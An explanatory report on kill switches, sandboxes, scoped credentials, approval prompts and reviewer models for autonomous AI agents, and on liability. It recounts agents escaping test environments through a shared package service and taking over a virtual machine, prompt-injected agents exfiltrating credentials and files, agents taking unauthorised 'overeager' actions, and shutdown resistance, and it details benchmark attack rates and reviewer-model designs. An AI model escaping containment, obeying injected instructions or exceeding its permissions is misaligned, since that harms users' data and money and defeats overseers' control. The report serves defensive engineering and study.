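# Kill switches and action boundaries for autonomous AI agents: how they work, when they hold, and how they affect legal liability

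## What are kill switches and action boundaries?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out on a real system, and the model reads the result and chooses again. An action boundary is a limit, set in advance, on what an agent may access, do or spend. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets a person or an automatic rule stop an agent that is already running.

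Kill switches are older than AI. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji give the example of refineries and chemical plants, where emergency shutdown systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Kill switches for AI became an urgent subject in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

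### One refund, step by step

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the CMA, Britain's consumer regulator, lists refunds among the jobs a business might give an agent. Suppose a shop has an agent handle refunds, and a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked.

The model cannot pay anyone. It takes in text and puts out text, and the rest is the work of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nearly the same one in its developer documentation. Applied to the kettle, it runs like this:

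1. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, a list of available tools (look up an order, issue a refund, send an email) and the customer's message.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to do something outside itself. Here it requests the order record.
3. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model, given the longer prompt, requests a £40 refund. The harness passes this to the payment service and adds the confirmation.
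5. The model writes a reply to the customer that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

The gap between a request and its execution matters most for safety. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. The email is sent only if the program that holds the account carries out that request, and conventional measures will stop that program whatever the model produces.

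Some boundaries are in place before step 1. The shop decides which tools go on the list. It can run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and other systems. It can also give the harness a scoped credential, a key that works only for named resources and actions, usually for a short time. If the key covers only refunds, the payment service itself would reject any other kind of transfer.

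Other boundaries apply after the model requests an action and before the harness executes it. Anthropic's harness checks each tool call against allow and deny rules, and developers can add a "hook", their own code that runs first and can reject the call. The shop might add an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. OpenAI's guide for agent builders recommends handing large refunds to a human, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Or the shop might use a reviewer model, a second AI model that checks proposed actions and can block or escalate them.

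A boundary blocks an action but leaves the agent running. When a tool call is rejected, Claude receives the rejection as if it were the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

To end the run itself, Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns through the loop and the money a run may cost. The harness gets the cost of each model response only once the response arrives, so a run can exceed its spending cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. The spending cap also counts only what the shop pays to use the model, so a run that paid out £40,000 in wrongful refunds might use very little of it.

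A kill switch can stop an agent once a problem is visible. TechTarget, a trade publication, gives the example of a support agent that issues refunds outside the shop's policy. The kill switch might disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and halt its current sessions, but it would not reverse refunds already paid.

### Before the action, or after the noticing

An action boundary blocks a prohibited action before it happens, without anyone having to notice a problem. For example, a payment service that rejects refunds above £50 will do so even when no one is watching or a deceptive message has misled the model. A kill switch works only after a person or a monitor has noticed a problem, so slow detection delays the shutdown.

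MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product whose kill switch depends on detection. In MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one component flags suspicious traffic, and a person reviews the flag and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If the administrator has written no detection rules, the first component forwards every request and flags nothing, so even a working kill switch has nothing to act on.

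Even people who notice a problem may not press the stop button. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.

Boundaries have the opposite weakness, since they cover only what somebody foresaw. The £50 limit allows a thousand wrongful refunds of £49, none of which looks unusual on its own, so something also has to monitor the total.

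A circuit breaker automatically halts an agent when a measured quantity, such as spending or error rate, passes a threshold. For example, it might halt an agent that issues more than £2,000 of refunds in an hour. It is a kill switch rather than an action boundary because it halts a running agent in response to a measurement, even though someone sets the threshold in advance. A heartbeat, by contrast, is a signal that must keep arriving for the agent to continue, so the agent halts when the signal stops.

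### Who is involved

The developer makes the model or the agent. The deployer, which is the shop in the example, uses it in a business or service. The user, here the customer with the kettle, gives the agent its task. An injured third party is harmed by the agent despite having no dealings with it. If the shop is an online marketplace, that could be a small seller whose balance is charged for refunds nobody was owed.

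One party can be responsible for an agent that another controls. In Britain, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that a business answers for an agent as it would for an employee, even if a third party designs or provides it. So a business is responsible to its customers for a model it did not build and cannot switch off, though it can stop using it. The developer's liability depends partly on product liability law, which covers design defects, or flaws in the design itself. A claimant often shows a defect by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. A missing action boundary or kill switch is an obvious candidate for such a defect.

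Cloud companies, data centres and chip makers complicate the picture, because some of the stops are in their hands.

### How much to stop

MuleSoft offers stops at four levels: a single request, a session, one agent, or a "tenant", meaning a customer's whole account. It argues for the smaller stops on the grounds that most platforms only let an operator shut down the runtime, the shared environment in which the agents run, which stops every healthy agent along with the bad one. The engineering point is fair, though MuleSoft is making it to sell a product. Adding the larger stops that Perez and Feldgoise et al. describe gives roughly seven levels.

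| Level | What a stop halts | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A single request or tool call | The run, which may try another way | Deployer |
| One run | One session or conversation | The agent's other sessions | Deployer |
| One agent | All of that agent's sessions | Neighbouring agents | Deployer |
| A fleet | Every agent on a shared runtime | The model; agents hosted elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
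| A customer account | Everything one customer runs with a supplier | Other customers' agents | Model or platform supplier |
| A whole model | New output from that model, for everyone | Tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The hardware | Whatever the chips or servers were running | Effects in other systems | Data centre or power utility |

Feldgoise and colleagues note that each layer has both targeted and broad options, so the rows do not run strictly from small to large. Disconnecting one chip may disturb fewer people than suspending one large customer. Their general rule is that the broader the stop, the more collateral damage it may do.

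Sometimes no available control stops only what needs to be stopped. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access to Fable returned on July 1.

### Why one big switch suits a factory better

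For the September 2026 Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked several researchers what such a switch would involve. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, began with the example of a factory, where one big switch shuts off all the machines. He said that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

The factory switch works because the machines stand in one building, on one power supply, under one owner, and stop working without power. None of this is true of the refund agent. Its model probably runs on the model provider's servers and its harness on a cloud company's, while a payment firm moves the money. Perez describes what happens when someone halts only one part. If they shut down the harness's server, the model keeps answering its other users, and someone can restart the harness elsewhere.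 If they stop the model, the harness keeps running with tool calls already issued. Cutting the electricity can corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it doesn't reverse payments already made.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, is less worried about local shutdowns. He told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but that a global shutdown is almost impossible. He seems right about both scales, and the difference between them explains much of the confusion, since people who say a kill switch is easy and people who say it cannot exist often have different rows of the table in mind. Even a local cutoff requires defenders to know where the system is running.

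Stopping industrial systems safely can also be difficult. Perez compares an escalator, which is generally safe to stop at once, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut the process down in a fixed order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. An AI agent can present all of these difficulties together. It also adds shutdown resistance, which is behaviour that prevents or delays the model's own shutdown.

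The closest thing to a single kill switch would be a hardware heartbeat. Nitzberg suggests building one into every data-centre chip, so that the chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in 2024 for chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thought they would need stronger protection against tampering. It also thought that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones had the mechanism.

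### Is "kill switch" the right name?

Several people who work on the problem dislike the term "kill switch". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that he would call it "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, finds it reductive to describe so many interconnected technologies as one switch. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, prefers to talk about containment. Perez has the most developed objection. He argues that stopping a system is a practice rather than a device. Someone must have the authority to stop the system, there must be a standard for what evidence justifies stopping it, and someone must answer for a stop that comes too late or should never have happened. In his view, calling all of this a switch makes a legal and organisational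 problem sound like an engineering one.

The objection applies to the idea of a single kill switch for AI, but it applies less to individual agents. Disabling one refund agent is much like pressing a button, and Feldgoise and colleagues use the term without trouble for a whole family of interventions.

Vendors also use the name "kill switch" for very different features. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, describes its kill switch for agents as manual. An administrator must disable three separate items to stop the agent from obtaining new access tokens. The feature described in ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* detects and stops automatic triggers that keep firing on the same records, largely so that customers do not pay for pointless activity. A buyer can't tell from the name alone what a kill switch stops or whether a person has to activate it.

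## How are action boundaries enforced outside the model?

The shop's £50 refund limit holds because the payment service enforces it without relying on the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains more generally that training and instructions change what an agent tends to do, while its environment limits what it can do.

In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instructions came from the user, so the defences inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network traffic and file access would have stopped the attack.

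### One refund through every check

Suppose the shop from the earlier example uses every kind of boundary, and the model requests a £40 refund for the cracked kettle. The harness first compares the request with a rule like this one:

```
when the model requests refund(order, amount, account):
    deny   if the agent has not looked up this order
    deny   if account is not the one that paid for the order
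    deny   if amount is more than £50, or more than the order cost
    deny   if amount + refunds in the past hour > £2,000
    allow  otherwise

when the model requests a tool that has no rule:
    deny
```

The kettle refund passes. The harness runs in a sandbox whose network rules allow connections only to the order database, the payment service and the mail server, so the request can reach the payment service. A broker outside the sandbox attaches the key, so nothing inside the sandbox can leak it. The payment service confirms that the key covers refunds and that the amount is within its own £50 limit, then pays. If the shop is only testing the agent, the key belongs to a test account and no money moves.

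These checks overlap on purpose. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message leads the agent to request a £400 payment to a stranger, the rule rejects the request. If the rule contains a mistake, the payment service still rejects the amount. None of the checks would catch a £40 refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition, because that request looks exactly like a legitimate one.

### Containers and virtual machines

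A container separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine, but it shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, before it reaches the real computer. A lighter option is to have the operating system restrict individual commands.

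Anthropic uses all three. Its chat product runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. This setup exposes very little, but the agent can't work on the user's own files. Claude Code has to work on those files, so Anthropic built it a command sandbox from operating system features. The sandbox adds little delay and cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer need a person's approval.

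Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office workers, runs code in a full virtual machine because most of its users could not judge whether a shell command is safe. The machine contains only the folders the user chooses to share, and the user can make a shared folder read-only or forbid deletions in it. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

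The virtual machine has drawbacks besides a slower start. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside it, and any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

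A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one in Claude Code applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local connectors to other software. For broader cover, Anthropic suggests running the command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine.

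### Outbound network rules

An agent that can read private files and reach the whole internet can leak those files, so a sandbox needs network rules as well. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. The first connection to a new domain normally prompts the user for approval, but an administrator can have these connections blocked without a prompt.

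Most database drivers ignore the sandbox's proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed address, and developers have to run those commands outside the sandbox. By default, the proxy checks the destination's name without decrypting the traffic, so it can't distinguish between downloading from GitHub and uploading private code to it. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains like GitHub's can let data out.

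Anthropic had this problem in its own product, Cowork. Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the allowed list. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to send a user's files through that address to a stranger's Anthropic account. The sandbox and the list had both worked as designed. Anthropic now treats an allowed domain as a grant of every function the domain offers, and it has added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

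### Tool rules and scoped credentials

Allow and deny rules apply to the request itself. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples from the settings OpenAI's own staff use for Codex, its coding agent. One rule lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, and another lets it read logs from running systems. Other rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Administrators set some of the limits, and staff can't override those.

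A rule of this kind matches the text of a command, but a harmless-looking command can start a program that does something else. The operating system's sandbox avoids this weakness by restricting the program while it runs. However, a rule on the amount can distinguish a £40 refund from a £4,000 one, while a sandbox that lets an agent reach the payment service cannot.

Scoped credentials limit the damage when both fail. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service. The agent's code can read that key but can do little with it, and the developer's main key stays outside the sandbox. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a broker like the shop's, which adds secrets to approved requests as they leave the sandbox. Storing the secrets in a secure vault is not enough if the developer then copies them into the agent's environment.

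Claude Code has a feature called masking, which gives the agent's commands a placeholder instead of the real password or token. A proxy substitutes the real one in traffic to approved destinations. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which makes some kinds of signed requests to Amazon's cloud fail.

A broker prevents the theft of a key, but an agent that can send requests through the broker can still do whatever the key permits, so the key's permissions have to be limited too. Cowork gives each virtual machine its own token with reduced permissions, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's.

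### Caps, and keeping test systems apart

Spending and rate caps limit actions that look acceptable individually. If the harness counts refunds separately for each conversation, fifty conversations can each reach a £2,000 cap. It is better to keep the total in the payment service, which handles every refund. The drawback is that honest customers will have to wait for their money when many claim at once, such as on the day a whole batch of kettles arrives cracked.

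Separating test systems from live ones keeps mistakes in testing from damaging anything valuable. The test agent gets invented customers, its own database and keys that work nowhere else. Anthropic recommends trying unvetted remote tools on fake data first. It adds that the host of a remote tool can change it at any time after a customer has approved it.

Read-only access is a useful compromise for agents that need real data. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that writes to the live system. The agent could still leak what it reads, so read-only access doesn't replace the network rules. A test environment is separate only if no route leads out of it, which is hard to guarantee.

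### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Many of these protections are off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex. The largest difference from Claude Code is that Codex starts with its command sandbox on.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On |
| Where commands can write | With the sandbox on, the working folder and a temporary folder | The current workspace, which includes temporary folders |
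| Network access for commands | With the sandbox on, none until a domain gets approval | Off |
| Stored secrets | Readable unless the user lists them for protection | The cloud version removes them before the agent starts |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | Claude may retry it outside, subject to the permission settings | Codex asks before it leaves the sandbox |

Claude Code relies on permission rules and approval prompts when its sandbox is off. The sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can still read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords. Codex users can make chosen files unreadable, according to OpenAI's configuration guide.

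By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox when the sandbox can't start or isn't available, as on ordinary Windows. A company that depends on the sandbox has to change a setting so that Claude Code exits instead. In Codex, a user who turns on network access gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on the separate feature that applies domain rules.

Web browsing needs different treatment because a page can contain hidden instructions, even when the agent only reads it. By default, Codex searches an index of stored pages that OpenAI maintains. This reduces its exposure to live pages, but OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results. Agents that operate a screen have weaker boundaries. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, and the user chooses which applications it may control.

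### Checking actions against a formal policy

Fixed rules work well for the refund agent because its job never changes, but they work poorly for a general assistant. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, point out that a payment tool is appropriate when the user asks for a refund and dangerous when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule has to permit the payment in both cases or forbid it in both. Several research groups have tried to solve this with policies that a program can check exactly.

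Most of them use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates banking, travel, office work and messaging on Slack. Some of the content the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to hijack it, which is called prompt injection. The benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks with no attack and 50% under attack, and 48% of the attacks succeeded.

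#### Rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (2025) has the simplest design. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One example rule requires an agent to ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. The tests used benchmarks other than AgentDojo. With the rules in place, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, down from as much as 79% in one category. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took a few milliseconds.

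The zero result is less impressive because people had written the rules from descriptions of the same hazards. A language model that saw a tenth of the cases wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. For the robot, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

#### Policies for each task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a new policy for every task and revise it as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require a summary on Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes adding the tools needed for it.

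Progent then passes the proposal to a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly. The solver finds that the new policy permits more than the old one, so the change needs approval. If a change only removes permissions, for example by restricting Slack messages to the user's own account, Progent applies it automatically. If a hidden instruction later leads the model to propose adding a tool for sending email, the solver will flag that as an expansion too, and the approver can refuse it.

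With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But Progent approved every policy expansion automatically in these tests, so the solver's findings never blocked an update. The 1.0% rate is therefore evidence that a language model can write good policies, but it provides little evidence for the formal guarantee. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. They had little to review because only 6% of the updates were expansions.

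*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports another team's rerun of Progent with hand-written policies. Again, no attack succeeded, and the agent still completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. The team's own system did about as well.

Unlike Progent's rules, which each apply to a single call, Sapien's policies cover sequences of calls, so what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and read. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear on that list. The model that writes the policy before the run receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, which keeps hidden instructions away from it. When the request relies on a document, such as a to-do list, to specify part of the task, Sapien fills in that part of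 the policy after the agent has fetched the document.

Tiffany and colleagues also ran a harsher test, in which they assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether the policy would permit any route to the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did. Agents restricted by the policies completed about as many tasks as unrestricted agents, within a few percent. The remaining 5–7% on AgentDojo is not comparable with Progent's 1.0%, because Progent's figure counts attacks that worked in practice, while Sapien's counts attacks that could have worked.

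#### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that directs the work. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and turns them into structured data, such as a list of client names. A separate, privileged model plans the work from the user's request alone, so hidden instructions in an email can't rewrite the plan. CaMeL labels everything that comes from an untrusted source, and its policies use the labels to allow or block tool calls. A policy could let the agent display an account number from a stranger's email but not send money to that account. *CaMeLoT* adds rules that cover a whole run, including requirements that something eventually happen.

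Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL makes developers change the agent's internal design and affects how many tasks the agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, acknowledges that data can keep a trusted label even when its value depends on something untrusted. Untrusted data can also influence which branch of a plan the agents follow. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a formally verified interpreter and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They still had to relax the defences for some kinds of task, though in their system a developer must do this explicitly.

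#### How far to trust the scores

AgentDojo's attack score can be too high or too low. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports the score alongside a count of the harmful calls that ran. On the Slack tasks with a Llama model, the system cut the score from 59.0% to 10.5%, but no harmful calls ran in the cases behind that 10.5%. On the banking tasks, the score fell from over 40% to zero with both models tested, but some payments that attackers had requested still went through to payees the user already knew. The score also missed nine office cases in which the agent carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered.

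Another doubt is that, with newer models, a boundary may block legitimate work without stopping any additional attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried 20 AgentDojo banking attacks on each of two current models with no defence, and none succeeded. Adding the paper's own gateway reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because its strict list of payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

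Twenty attempts with one well-known attack is a mild test, though, and the models still made seven requests that served the attacker. The gateway blocked all seven. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. A boundary that doesn't depend on the model is therefore useful when an attacker can keep trying.

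The lost tasks still matter because people remove boundaries that interfere with their work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that blocks the agent's actions whenever the policy checker fails. That is the safer choice, but the paper warns that overly narrow policies lead developers to disable protection entirely.

Every system here also depends on agents being unable to bypass the checker. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) addresses this by moving enforcement into the kernel, which gives the agent channels only to the functions its task needs. Rules like these still mostly cannot control agents that operate a screen, because a click at some point on a screen has no recipient or amount for a rule to check. Shi and colleagues say that their method does not yet cover graphical interfaces.

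### Shared services and OpenAI's redesign

Even a well-isolated agent usually needs something from outside, such as software packages, and the system that supplies it becomes part of the boundary. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents under test that ran in containers without direct internet access and got their packages from an internal service. Many other workloads also used this service, often with the same credential. The service could connect to the internet, and the agents found flaws in it that let them reach the internet too.

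Repairing the flaws did not stop agents from getting out. In early July 2026, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could request. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents got out through a different flaw on July 8. The next day, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. OpenAI's network controls blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet, so it went through the package service instead.

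On July 20, OpenAI required all of these workloads to run in small virtual machines and at first denied them outbound network access. It later removed the package service from the environment. Its longer-term design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine.

Under that design, high-risk code must run in sandboxes that use virtual machines. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the wider cluster of computers, so an agent that gets past the sandbox's controls is still restricted by the cluster's. Other controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, except to a service that supplies stored pages for specific jobs.

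OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. This addresses the failure most directly, since a second firewall would have done little about a package service that both firewalls trusted. The two layers also help only if they are independent, because if both took their settings from one system, an agent that controlled it could open both. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, because routine software changes can open new gaps.

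Anthropic's experience suggests that such a design is most likely to fail in its custom-built parts. Across the company's products, the weaknesses appeared in parts it had built itself, including the network proxy, while the established hypervisors and container software held up.

The redesign delayed OpenAI's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI had slowed its testing and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI planned to keep work on Astra, then an upcoming model, paused until its workloads had moved to the new system.

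In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent testing organisation that examined the incident, calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations are the same, will try their hardest to find the holes. Her argument is strongest for agents that can write and run code for hours, as OpenAI's could. The refund agent can only look up an order, issue a refund and send an email, so it has far fewer ways to find a hole.

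## How well do approval prompts, reviewer models and instructions restrain an agent?

Deciding whether a kettle really arrived cracked takes judgement, which fixed limits can't provide. The shop could have an employee approve each refund, have a second model check it, or write "refund only damaged goods" into the agent's standing instructions and trust the agent to comply. Most of the evidence on these options comes from coding agents, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

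### Approval prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that Claude Code could originally read files freely but paused for permission before changing a file or running almost any command.

Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment.

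A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped just six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

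The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone protecting a live database might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, since the stakes never changed. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people check each prompt less carefully as they see more of them.

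Many approval prompts also give people little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval designs, found that most products show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file, usually accompany other kinds of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let every action run without a prompt, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

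As of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that offers wider permissions after a long run of approvals could therefore be offering them to users who don't trust the agent any more than before.

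Sandboxing leaves people with fewer prompts to review. The 84% cut mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, but it doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

#### Everyday tasks and plain language

Clearer prompts seem to help, but not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words.

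| Who decided | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model cleared some actions and referred the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model in the second group referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so a person approved each one that went ahead. The participants who wrote rules also had most decisions sent back to them, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

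A traveller might want some of these actions. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan's measure therefore counts departures from the task, which are often harmless. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, after the initial random assignment.

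#### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience in interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

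Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but few interruptions look like safety stops. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and found that the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32%, while Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic has since acknowledged that this style of supervision needs users who are technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off track, which gets harder as commands grow more complex and people run several agents at once.

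The same research covers a wider range of agents through a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on Anthropic's public interface for developers. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for the most complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest. Claude classified the calls individually, without seeing the customer's whole system, and a human counted as "involved" may still approve every request.

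Agents can also pause on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### Reviewer models

A reviewer model isn't subject to fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, which uses such a model, blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026.

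Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a reviewer model screens an agent's actions. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, skip the reviewer. Other actions go through a fast first check, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. An action that passes this check runs; otherwise, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

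The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and it removes tool results because they might contain hidden instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't always verify details, such as who owns a computing job that the agent tries to cancel.

Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the decision to a person. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar circuit breaker in Codex, which ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

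#### How often they are wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help by doing something the user hadn't authorised. The first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

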